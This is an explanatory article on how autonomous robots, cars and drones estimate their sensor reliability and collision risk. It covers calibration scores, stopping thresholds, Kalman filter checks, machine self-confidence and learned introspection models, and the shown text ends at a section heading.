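# How autonomous agents estimate the reliability of their sensors and their own ability to avoid hazards

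## What an agent's self-assessment is and how it is scored

Autonomous agents such as delivery robots and driverless cars can misperceive their surroundings or make plans that fail. Self-assessment is an agent's estimate of how reliable its perception is or how likely its plan is to succeed. The planner, which chooses routes or sequences of actions, can use this estimate to slow down, keep further from obstacles, pick another route or ask a person for help. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the name "machine self-confidence" and split it into five factors: the expected outcome of the task, the quality of the algorithm that computes the plan, the quality of the agent's models and data, the match between its objective and the user's intent, and its past experience. So far they have worked out how to compute the first two and only sketched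 the rest.

### One corridor, two estimates

Suppose a delivery robot can reach an office through a glass-walled corridor or by a longer route through the goods entrance. The robot maps its surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Glass may let the pulses through, in which case the map shows open floor where there is a wall. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, a system for mapping architectural glass, show that a robot without glass detection can plan paths straight through panes. *Autonomous social robot navigation in unknown urban environments using semantic segmentation* (2022) reports that glass doors were the main source of collisions for a robot that steered by lidar alone.

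Perception reliability is the probability that what a sensor and its software report about the scene is accurate enough for the task. In the corridor, that means every pane near the robot's path appears in the map in roughly the right place. Guo and colleagues count both missing and misplaced panes as errors, because a missing pane endangers the robot and a misplaced one blocks floor it could have used. Over 2.1 km of driving in nine scenes, the panoramic version of their system mapped 89.1% of the glass within 2 m of the robot and 91.5% of the glass between 2 and 5 m away, while falsely marking about 15 one-metre cubes per frame as occupied. A rival method, MonoGlass3D, mapped 98.1% of the glass within 2 m but produced 290 false cubes per frame. Where such false obstacles accumulated, the planned path became shorter or disappeared.

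These are averages, which the researchers computed afterwards against glass they had marked by hand. A robot at the entrance to the corridor needs a figure for the panes in front of it, which varies from pane to pane. *TOPGN* (2024), a lidar method for transparent obstacles, found that detection depends on the pane's tilt, material and thickness. The camera method in the 2022 navigation study failed to detect glass doors when the robot faced them directly at close range, because the door's edges were outside the image.

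The second estimate, the hazard-avoidance forecast, is the agent's stated probability that it will avoid collision, or another named failure, over a given stretch of time or route. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) built such forecasters for cars that steer directly from camera images. A neural network uses a short run of recent images to estimate the probability that the car will be safe a set number of frames later. For their small physical car, "safe" meant staying in the right-hand lane.

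The two estimates can differ widely. Say the robot has a 10% chance of leaving a glass pane off its map, and 1% of the panes it misses lie across its path. Its chance of driving into the glass is then only 0.1%. Even with perfect perception, though, the robot can still collide with somebody who steps out of an office.

The planner turns both estimates into limits on speed, clearance and route. The low-level controller, which converts the plan into motor commands many times a second, must obey the speed and clearance limits. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and takes 0.74 seconds to process a frame (GlassGuard's average) needs about 5 m to stop from 2.5 m/s and about 8 m from 3.3 m/s. The panoramic system had found 71% of the glass by the time the robot was 5 m away, but only 58% by 8 m, so the faster robot would detect more of the glass too late to stop. If a pane may stand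 half a metre from its mapped position, the planner adds half a metre to the clearance it keeps. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide has only 0.45 m to spare on each side, so the planner must get better evidence about the panes or rule out the corridor. It also rules out the corridor if the forecast stays too poor at every permitted speed. GlassGuard implements only the route limit, by marking panes as obstacles on the map. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with example runs but did not measure how often the robot completed its trips safely.

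### Calibration and resolution

One trip cannot show whether a stated probability was right. The robot may say 10% and collide, or say 10% and arrive, and both are what a 10% chance allows. Testing needs many trips. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that of all trips given a 10% chance of collision, about one in ten ends in one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for a classifier as

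P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Overconfidence, in which an agent states a lower chance of error or failure than the observed frequency, is the dangerous form of miscalibration. The 2017 paper made the problem widely known by showing that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate, while a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

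However, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) points out, anyone can construct a perfectly calibrated set of forecasts by issuing the overall frequency every time. Suppose the robot's owner has records of 10,000 trips through glass-walled corridors, 100 of which ended in a collision. A program that prints "1%" before every trip is perfectly calibrated on those records, but it is useless for choosing between trips because it gives the same answer for a frosted partition in good light as for a clear pane at night. It lacks resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates cases that end in failure from those that do not.

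The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. For the program that always prints 1%, the hundred collisions contribute 0.99² each and the other 9,900 trips 0.01² each, which averages to 0.0099. The score looks excellent only because collisions are rare. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to take it apart:

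Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often the event occurred when that probability was given. Forecasters call this term "reliability", which is unrelated to the reliability of a sensor. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall rate r. Uncertainty equals r(1 − r), here 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The constant forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats uncertainty as the benchmark, so a forecast is useful only if it scores lower, which requires its resolution to exceed its calibration error.

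Log loss replaces the squared gap with a logarithm:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

An agent that states a zero chance of collision and then collides receives an infinite log loss. Lane argues that a good forecaster should never give zero probability to a possible event, but also notes that one mislabelled record can dominate the score. Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability.

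### Diagrams, bins and what they hide

A reliability diagram shows calibration by itself. It groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average forecast. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. If the forecasts are chances of collision, points above the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because collisions happen more often than the agent predicted. For forecasts of safety, such as those of Mao and colleagues, points below the diagonal do. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

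The placement of the bins affects ECE a good deal when failures are rare. The table shows scores for four forecasters on the same 10,000 trips, with ECE computed over ten bins of equal width. Suppose 90 of the 100 collisions happened on the 1,000 trips that passed clear, unframed glass, and the other 10 happened on the remaining 9,000 trips.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
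| Always states 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Always states 0% | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.01 |
| States 9% for clear glass, 0.11% elsewhere | 0.0092 | 0.038 | 0 |
| States 0.1% for clear glass, 1.1% elsewhere | 0.0101 | 0.077 | 0 |

The forecaster that states 9% and 0.11% identifies the tenth of trips that contain nine-tenths of the collisions. This is useful for planning, but its Brier score is only 7% better than the constant forecast's, while its log loss is 32% better. The forecaster in the last row gives higher collision probabilities to the safer trips, yet its ECE is zero because all its forecasts fall into the lowest bin, between 0 and 10%, where their average happens to match the average collision rate. Bins holding equal numbers of forecasts would reveal the error. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes binned ECE as a diagnostic that depends heavily on the binning scheme,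 and this is an extreme case.

The Brier score and log loss assess the overall quality of the probabilities, including resolution, as Prati and Johari (2026) explain in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. A forecaster can therefore improve its Brier score while its calibration gets worse, if it gains enough resolution. This means the Brier score is not necessarily a better measure of calibration than ECE, although Mao and colleagues, like many others, read a lower value of either as a sign of better calibration.

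Miscalibrated scores can often be corrected, provided that higher scores go with more failures. The engineer fits a curve that converts the raw score z into a probability, using outcomes from held-out trips, which played no part in training. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in the S-shaped curve σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling fits a single number T in σ(z/T), so a T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards one half. It cannot change a probability that is already one half, which is a problem for a network trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and then used where failures are rare. Platt scaling can change it by adjusting b. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never descends but can otherwise take any shape, though *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration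 Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that it varies more when there are few held-out outcomes. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, and found that smooth curves beat methods based on bins. All these methods assume that the held-out trips resemble future trips.

Recalibration does little for resolution, because these curves keep the order of the scores or merge neighbouring ones. Mao and colleagues tested a simple image network on a physical car, forecasting 90 frames ahead. Recalibration cut its ECE from 0.280 to 0.075, but its Brier score fell only from 0.268 to 0.216, when always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. For one forecaster on a simulated racing car, 180 frames ahead, they report an ECE of 0.0007 after recalibration and a Brier score of 0.2635. A truly calibrated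 forecaster of a yes-or-no event cannot score above 0.25, because the uncertainty term never exceeds that. Either errors cancel inside the bins or the two figures describe different sets of forecasts, and in both cases we cannot conclude from the low ECE that the probabilities are sound.

### When the robot should stop

A probability becomes useful to the planner once it has something to compare it with. Let C be the cost of stopping and L the cost of a collision, and assume that stopping always prevents the collision. If the robot proceeds with collision probability p, its expected cost is p × L. If it stops, it pays C for certain. Stopping is cheaper when p × L > C, that is, when

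p > C / L.

The rule has long been used in weather forecasting, for decisions such as whether to grit a road. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). The rule also applies to milder measures, such as slowing down. If slowing down carries a penalty S and lowers the collision probability from p to q, it is worthwhile when (p − q) × L > S.

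Now suppose a stop causes a loss of 1, for the delay, and a collision causes a loss of 10,000. The threshold for stopping is then a collision chance of 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of hitting a pane in the corridor is 5 in 10,000 but the agent states 0.5 in 10,000, it proceeds, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the 1 it would lose by stopping. Over a thousand such trips, the owner can expect to lose 5,000 instead of 1,000. The error changes the agent's decision because the stated and true chances are on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent that stated 5 in 10,000 when the true chance was 50 in 10,000 would also be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would still stop.

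A robot that stops unnecessarily loses at most the penalty for stopping, which is 1 here, whereas one that wrongly proceeds can lose up to 9,999. This is a reason to worry more about overconfidence than underconfidence, but too much caution is also a problem, because a robot that stops at every pane delivers nothing.

Poor resolution also adds expense, and the amount depends on the costs of stopping and of colliding. If a collision costs only 50 in the 10,000 recorded trips, the threshold is 2%. The forecaster that always gives 1% never stops, and its hundred collisions cost 5,000. The one that gives 9% for clear glass and 0.11% elsewhere stops 1,000 times and has 10 collisions, for a total of 1,500. If a collision costs 10,000, as before, both forecasters stop on every trip, because even 0.11% is eleven times the threshold, and the extra resolution saves nothing. A designer therefore cannot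 judge a self-assessment without knowing which decisions it will inform. Only the true probability avoids this dependence. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it minimizes avoidable expense at every ratio of costs.

The rule also assumes that the stated probability is accurate. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) derives the same threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast but does not use it as an operating rule for its own predictions. The corridor robot's forecasts must be accurate at probabilities around 1 in 10,000, which is hard to test because even a long record of trips may contain hardly any collisions.

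Researchers disagree about how to obtain a probability good enough for that comparison. Some derive it from the agent's own probability model of its sensors and surroundings. Others distrust such models and either train a second model on recorded failures or take the confidence directly from the planner, which may now be a language model or a learned policy. Other researchers bound the error at a chosen rate instead of estimating a probability, and some engineers would keep the robot's safety independent of its confidence.

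## Deriving confidence from the agent's own probability model

Many planners already use probabilities to represent how far the wheels may slip, where a glass pane probably stands, and which way a pedestrian may turn. Researchers who derive an agent's self-assessment from these probabilities argue that it needs little else. A robot new to a glass corridor has no collisions to learn from, but it can simulate the planned trip thousands of times and count how often it hits the glass. It can also vary one factor at a time, such as the lidar's noise or the time spent searching for a route, to find out which one lowers its predicted chance of success. A supervisor can then give a slow algorithm more time, but should send the robot another way if the route itself is dangerous.

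### How a filter reports its own error

The approach works best for sensors, where engineers have used it for decades. A Kalman filter is an algorithm that tracks a quantity through noisy readings, here the robot's distance to a wall. It keeps an estimate x̂ and a variance P, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. When the robot moves, the filter shifts the estimate by the distance driven and adds a variance Q for wheel slip, so the variance before the next reading is P⁻ = P + Q. When the lidar returns a reading z, whose noise has variance R, the filter computes the innovation ν, the gap between the reading and the predicted value x̂⁻. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction K of that gap:

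ν = z − x̂⁻

S = P⁻ + R

K = P⁻ / S

x̂ = x̂⁻ + Kν

P = (1 − K) P⁻

In a Kalman filter, S is the variance that the innovations (the differences between readings and predictions) should have if the process noise variance Q and the sensor noise variance R are right. Suppose Q is 0.032 m² and R is 0.01 m², a typical lidar error of 10 cm. After a few readings, the variance of the filter's estimate, P, settles at 0.008 m², a typical error of 9 cm. The formula for P does not use the readings, so the filter reports 9 cm whether they agree closely with its predictions or scatter widely around them. The reported error is therefore only as accurate as the values of Q and R that the engineer supplied.

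Suppose that reflections from glass double the lidar's typical error to 20 cm and the engineer leaves R unchanged. The true error of the estimate settles at 17 cm, almost twice the reported figure. *Estimation with Applications to Tracking and Navigation*, a 2001 textbook by Bar-Shalom, Li and Kirubarajan, describes two tests that detect this mismatch.

The normalised estimation error squared divides the actual squared error by the reported variance:

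(x − x̂)² / P

When the filter tracks several quantities, the formula becomes (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂), where P is a matrix. The average should equal the number of quantities, which is 1 in the example. For a sound filter with normally distributed errors, the average over 100 independent runs lies between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. The filter in the example averages about 0.028 / 0.008 = 3.5, so it is overconfident. An average well below 0.74 would show that the filter overstates its error.

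This test requires the true position x, which engineers have in simulation or can get from an external tracking system. The innovation test doesn't need the true position, so it can run while the robot drives. It averages ν² / S over successive readings. The average should again be about 1, with the same limits for 100 readings. In the example, the innovations have a variance of 0.10 m² but the filter predicts 0.05 m², so the average is about 2.

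The innovation test, which compares readings with predictions, misses some errors. If the lidar always reads 20 cm too long, the estimate soon shifts by 20 cm as well, and readings and predictions then agree. Comparing the estimate with the true position would reveal the offset. The test is even less useful for a glass pane that lets the laser through, because the pane produces no reading to compare with a prediction.

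### From sensor error to a chance constraint

To turn this error into a collision probability, the planner compares it with the room the robot has. If the robot's side should pass a flat pane at a distance d, and the error in that distance is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the robot hits the pane when the error uses up the whole gap:

P(collision) = Φ(−d / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. When the filter tracks the pane's distance directly, σ is the square root of P. When the positions of the robot and the pane come from separate sources with independent errors, the planner adds their variances before taking the square root. With a gap of 30 cm and the reported σ of 9 cm, the collision probability is about 4 in 10,000.

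A chance constraint is a planning rule that rejects any plan whose estimated collision probability exceeds a set limit. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires a minimum gap of 3.09σ, which is 28 cm with the filter's σ, so the planner accepts the path. With the true σ of 17 cm, the collision probability is nearly 4%, about ninety times the estimate. The minimum gap would then be 52 cm, but the 1.5 m corridor leaves the robot only 45 cm on each side, so the planner would have ruled out the corridor if the filter had been correct.

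A trip passes many panes, so the planner needs to limit the chance of collision over the whole route. The chance that at least one of several collisions happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A planner that checks 20 points can therefore allow each a twentieth of the limit, which raises the minimum gap from 28 to 35 cm. This is safe but often too cautious, because neighbouring points share much of the same error and the sum counts it repeatedly. The planner can also simulate whole trips with random slips and sensor errors and count the collisions. Simulation works for irregular shapes and moving people, but rare events require many runs. At a collision chance of 1 in 10,000, a million simulated trips contain about a hundred collisions, enough to estimate the chance to within roughly 20%.

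### Machine self-confidence

Engineers trust a well-tuned Kalman filter's estimate of its own error because simulations and real sensor data have confirmed it. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) aims to extend this approach to the whole planner. Engineers could come to trust a robot's confidence in its plan in the same way, provided that confidence reflects how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task.

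*Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (Hutchins et al., 2015) introduced the idea of machine self-confidence. Hutchins and colleagues had human experts judge where a system's perception and decision-making would break down, and enter confidence values by hand for display to the operator. An expert may know about a weakness that the robot's model leaves out, such as a camera that fails in low sun. But experts have to anticipate each kind of situation and, as Israelsen and colleagues point out, reset the values whenever the context changes.

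The Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework computes confidence values from quantities that the planner already produces. It is designed for Markov decision processes, a standard way of describing a task to a planner. A Markov decision process lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state. A solver is the algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

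In the running example, a doughnut delivery truck drives on a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. The table lists the five factors and, for each, a change that should lower it.

| Factor | Question | Change that lowers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
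| Outcome assessment | Will this policy bring acceptable results? | An extra stop far from the destination | Computed |
| Solver quality | How close does the solver come to a good policy? | Fewer simulated futures per decision | Computed |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | Coarser steps of time and distance | Sketched |
| Alignment with user intent | Do the rewards express what the user wants? | Unclear instructions from the supervisor | Sketched |
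| Past experience | How did earlier trips go? | Failures on the same road network | Sketched |

### Outcome assessment

The agent first simulates the policy many times and adds up the rewards of each run, without discounting, to get a total z. An evaluator supplies the lowest acceptable total, z*. For the truck, z* = 0 means that it must arrive within ten time steps without being caught. The agent then averages the amounts by which runs beat the standard, counting zero for runs that fall short, and does the same for the shortfalls:

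U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

outcome score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run beats the standard.

This score measures margins, so the planner cannot use it as a collision probability. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' test cases, half the runs end at 25 and half at −5. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67, although the agent misses the standard half the time. If 99 runs in 100 end at 10 and the last ends at −198, the score is still 0.67, but the agent misses the standard only 1% of the time. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer variants that weigh large deviations more heavily or use separate limits for gains and losses.

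They also defend the use of margins. An engineer has less confidence in a bridge that will probably just hold than in one that will probably hold with plenty to spare. A high chance of barely succeeding may deserve the same suspicion, and a supervisor might well want to know about it. McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* proposes a display for lunar rovers that marks several standards on the distribution of simulated totals, so that the supervisor can see how confidence falls as the standard rises. The stopping rule p > C / L, however, requires a plain probability of success, p, which the planner estimates as the fraction of runs that meet the standard by any margin. The score then equals 2p − 1, and engineers can check p against real trips with the Brier score.

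In the truck simulations, the outcome score was higher when the truck had more ways to avoid the gang. On one typical network, 10,000 runs under the best possible policy formed two clusters, deliveries and captures, with slightly more captures, and the score was below zero. Since no policy could do better in that model, the low score reflected a hard task rather than a weak planner. The researchers then compared three networks with 1,000 runs each. The score was −1 where the truck had no way past the gang, higher but still negative where a few paths led to the destination, and positive where the truck had several escape routes.

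A low outcome score points to a difficult road network only if the agent has the best policy. When the researchers stopped the solver too early on the easiest of the three networks, every simulated run ended below zero and the score fell to −1, the same as on the network with no way through. The forecast was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw only the score would wrongly attribute it to the roads.

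### Solver quality

The second factor distinguishes these cases by comparing the solver on board with a better one. A truck has limited computing power and time, so it uses an approximate solver. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a "trusted" solver that uses more resources than the vehicle has available. That paper accepts any solver as the reference, even a very poor one, while the 2025 paper by Israelsen and colleagues calls for one that is at least fairly good, though not necessarily optimal.

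Before deployment, engineers run the trusted solver on many training problems, simulate its policies, and record the mean and standard deviation of the total reward. They then train a model to predict these two figures from features of the problem, such as the number of junctions. The truck example used two neural networks and 341 randomly generated road networks. Once deployed, the agent simulates the policy from its own less computationally demanding solver and compares the results with the prediction for the trusted one, so it doesn't have to run the trusted solver on the new problem.

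The comparison treats both sets of rewards as normal distributions, with means μc and μt and standard deviations σc and σt for the cheap and trusted solvers. It starts with the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

H² = 1 − √(2σcσt / (σc² + σt²)) × exp(−(μc − μt)² / (4(σc² + σt²)))

Distance alone does not show which solver is better, or whether the difference matters. Two very narrow distributions with means of 1 and 2 hardly overlap, yet the gap is trivial if rewards on other problems range from −1,000 to 1,000. The researchers therefore give the distance a sign and scale it by f, the difference in means divided by the full range of rewards seen in training:

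q = sign(μc − μt) × √f × H

solver score = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

A score near 0 means the lower-compute solver is much worse than the other, 1 means the two are equally good, and a score near 2 means the lower-compute solver is much better. Both the 2018 and 2025 papers print q/5 in the exponent, but that gives a score of only 1.10 at q = 1, where the score levels off according to their text. Using 5q instead gives 1.99.

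In one constructed example, a low-compute solver with a lower mean and a wider spread scores 0.667 when training rewards span 5 points, and 0.002 when they span 0.05. The score therefore depends on which problems the engineers chose for training. It also ignores spread whenever the means are equal, because f is then zero and the score is exactly 1. A solver that delivers faster but gets caught more often could match the trusted solver's average and score 1, which is a serious gap for hazard avoidance. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the normal distribution is also a rough fit, because the truck's rewards often form two clusters.

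The score was tested on solvers that use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures a set number of moves ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted solver looked 9 moves ahead. Solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead scored about the same as the trusted one, and those that looked 1 to 3 ahead scored much lower. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, only the solvers that looked 22 and 28 moves ahead scored about the same as it did. A supervisor would want to know before dispatch that a search depth that was ample on the small network was far too shallow on the large one.

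Looking further ahead did not always improve the score. On the large network, the solver that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, higher than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. The researchers suggest that the mid-range solvers detected enough of the danger to delay moving, which lost them points, while the one-move solver kept going.

In these two tests, the researchers simulated the trusted solver directly. They used the neural networks' predictions in further tests on the small network, where they varied the chance that the truck goes the intended way. The trusted solver now looked 8 moves ahead. When the truck went the intended way 75% of the time, a one-move solver scored much lower and a three-move solver slightly lower. At 25%, looking far ahead helps less because the truck so often ends up somewhere else, and the one-move solver was only moderately worse than the trusted one, while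 the three-move solver was slightly better.

All these tests were run in simulation, and the same kind of model produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. They show that the two scores respond sensibly to harder roads and weaker solvers, but not that a real truck would succeed as often as its simulations suggest. They also assume that the truck perceives its surroundings correctly. In a study that Israelsen and Ahmed summarize, 255 people made better dispatch decisions when they saw the scores, but the truck they supervised was also simulated.

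### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a wrong model produces confident wrong answers. If 60% of 10,000 simulated trips succeed, the statistical error is only about half a percentage point. But suppose fuel prices rise and the gang starts to wait in ambush, while the truck's model still assumes a chase. All 10,000 runs then contain the same mistake, and running more of them only makes the wrong figure more precise. The solver score doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the trusted solver uses the same model.

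The model-validity factor should detect this. Israelsen and colleagues suggest comparing the logs of real trips with the model's transition probabilities, much as the innovation test compares readings with predictions. The truck has no logs before its first trip on a new network, so it can make a forecast but cannot yet check the model behind it. During the trip, it could do as Conlon and colleagues' mobile robot did and reassess its chances whenever its observations become too improbable under its model. The new forecast would still be only as good as the model it then uses.

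*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, addresses the objection more directly with assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list what each of the robot's algorithms assumes and write a small program to check each assumption. Some programs check inputs, such as whether the camera has little noise, the wheels turn at the expected speed and obstacles stay still. Others check results, such as whether the map remains consistent and the robot approaches its goal at the expected rate. The checks start before the robot moves and continue throughout the task. In the glass corridor, one such check might compare the open floor detected by the lidar with door frames in the camera image.

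The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger within a time limit, using an overhead camera. The robot made 41 runs in each of four mazes. They disturbed the runs by adding camera noise or distortion, changing the robot's speed, or making it drift to one side. The robot tended to take longer when the checks detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes.

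To turn violations into a forecast, the robot first estimates how long the trip would take if all assumptions held. It allows 4 seconds for each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by top speed, and adds the time already spent. It then finds the 15 moments in past runs whose recent pattern of violations was most like the present one. For each moment, it divides the time that run actually took by the time estimated at that moment, and uses the result to multiply the current estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 160 seconds and the limit is 300. A multiplier of 1.5 gives 240 seconds, which is within the limit, while a multiplier of 2 gives 320, which exceeds it. If 9 of the 15 multipliers give times within the limit and all count equally, the chance of success is 60%. In the experiment, closer matches counted for more.

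Gautam and colleagues based the forecasts on past runs from the first two mazes and tested them on the other two. They compared the method with a simpler forecaster that used only the robot's average speed and its progress so far. Early in the task, when the robot had made little progress to measure, the assumption checks separated successes from failures better than the simpler forecaster did. The simpler forecaster improved as the run went on, and a combination of both did best overall. These results support the claim that tracking assumptions gives early warning in unfamiliar surroundings. They do not show that the forecasts are calibrated, because the researchers measured only how well the forecasts ranked the runs.

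The test also favoured the method because the robot had a check for each thing the researchers disturbed (camera noise, distortion, speed and drift). They had left out a check of the camera's position and direction because it was too difficult to write, and they did not move the camera in the test. Other checks might still catch a displaced camera, since it could make the robot's movements look wrong. In the experiment, camera noise often triggered the wheel checks as well. But a pane of glass that neither lidar nor camera detects may violate the assumption that obstacles are visible without triggering any check until the robot hits it.

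Self-assessment also takes considerable effort to program. The code that drove the robot ran to 1,100 lines, and the self-assessment code ran to more than 2,700. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers of complex robots could list all their assumptions, let alone know which ones matter. They also note that a broken assumption need not cause failure; for example, the truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles break down. Gautam and colleagues found that a robot can manage with fewer checks. Every subset they tried did substantially better than chance from the start, and after a tenth of the task the subsets performed about equally well. Checking only the sensors worked well for the effort involved, though the researchers warn that other robots may need a different selection of checks.

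Assumption tracking also gives up some of the probability model's appeal. The checks can detect a drifting wheel before anything goes wrong, but the robot learns how much the drift will delay it from past runs. This experiment used 82 runs, some of which failed. Without such records, the robot could still raise an alarm but could not give the planner a probability.

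## Learning confidence from recorded failures

Assumption checks and probability models cover only the failures that a designer thought of. Cameras also fail on wet tiles, along dark skirting boards and during sudden turns, and nobody can list every such case in advance. To learn confidence from data instead, researchers run the perception system, record where it was wrong, and train a second model, called an introspection model, to recognise similar cases from the raw images. They can do this without knowing why the errors happen.

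Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, give another reason to measure a vision algorithm's errors instead of deriving them. The usual formulas assume that the algorithm has matched each point in one image to the same point in the next. When reflections or repeated patterns cause false matches, the real error can be much larger than the formulas predict.

### Predicting when a drone's vision will fail

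In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained an introspection model for a small drone that flew through forest with one forward-facing camera. The drone's vision software estimated depth from successive images, and its planner then sorted 78 possible flight paths, each 5 m long, into colliding and collision-free. A depth error affects planning when it puts a path in the wrong group, so the researchers labelled each image with the fraction of paths that the drone had sorted correctly.

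The researchers mounted a stereo camera beside the drone's own camera to find out which paths were really clear. A stereo camera works out depth from the difference between its two lenses' images. Both systems ran during the same flights, so nobody had to label images by hand. The researchers collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, trained on 50,000 and tested on the rest. They kept continuous stretches of video together because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

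The introspection model combined a network for single frames with another for the motion between frames. It gave each image a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved sideways, up or down without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell. The researchers chose these movements because rotation and overexposure were known to disrupt the vision software.

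In the test on recorded images, Daftry and colleagues discarded the images with the worst scores from the introspection model and measured the depth error on the rest. The error was smaller than when they discarded images according to the vision software's estimate of its own variance. They repeated the comparison with two other depth methods. With one that made larger errors, the software's estimate was little better than chance at identifying bad images, while the introspection model still identified them. This result counts against taking confidence from the perception system itself, although the variance was averaged over all pixels, a crude measure that can be low even when the depth of one nearby tree is badly wrong.

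With the introspection model, the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to step in. That was further than it flew without the model, and the gain was largest in dense forest. These flights tested the alarm and the evasive movements together, so they don't show how much the alarm itself helped. Changing viewpoint every so often might help a single-camera drone even without an alarm, but the researchers did not test this by flying it with randomly timed movements.

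They also tested how well the score ranked images but did not test its calibration. If the score were a true probability of crashing, the stopping rule p > C / L would justify a threshold of 0.5 only where a crash was exactly twice as bad as an evasive movement.

### Locating the error in the image

A robot in a corridor needs to know which parts of an image are unreliable, whereas a single score for the whole image is enough to make a drone dodge. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) trains a model to find the unreliable patches and predict the type of error in each. The wheeled robot in the study used two cameras to decide whether each point on a grid of floor ahead was free of obstacles. For training, Rabiee and Biswas added a Kinect, a depth camera that measures distance with infrared light, and treated its readings as correct.

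They located each grid point in the left camera's image, cut out the patch around it, and gave the patch one of four labels: obstacle correctly detected, free floor correctly detected, obstacle missed, or false obstacle. A robot should slow down or keep clear where it may be missing an obstacle, but it may only need to look again where it detects a false one.

The robot drove more than 1.4 km indoors and outdoors, collecting 120,000 images that yielded about 6 million patches. The researchers trained and tested the network on separate drives. To estimate the network's uncertainty, they ran each patch through it 20 times, switching off random units each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. Accuracy averaged over the four labels was about 90%. It rose above 96% when they dropped the 30% of patches with the most varied predictions, though a moving robot would still have to decide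 how to handle those patches.

Most of the errors that the model predicted with confidence involved either reflections and glare or dark strips at the bottom of walls. The researchers had not told the model about either, which supports the argument for learning from data. They then replaced the obstacle detector with a different stereo method and retrained the model. The original detector failed on a plain wall but the new one did not, and both mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle. The model predicted each detector's behaviour correctly. An introspection model is therefore specific to one perception system, and Rabiee and Biswas accept in their 2023 paper that engineers must retrain or at least adjust it whenever they update the perception software.

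The model also inherits the blind spots of the sensor that supplies its labels. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so outdoor training had to be done in weak light. Glass would be a worse problem. If the infrared light passes through a pane and the cameras see only the floor beyond, both register free floor, and the patch enters the training data as a correct detection. The 2023 paper suggests better sources of labels, such as an expensive lidar on a few robots in a fleet, or a detailed 3D reconstruction that is too slow to run on the move. A robot can also check its earlier estimates against later ones, which are usually more accurate because they use more observations. However, if every sensor misses the pane, the training data will contain no error for the model to learn from.

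### Turning perception errors into route choices
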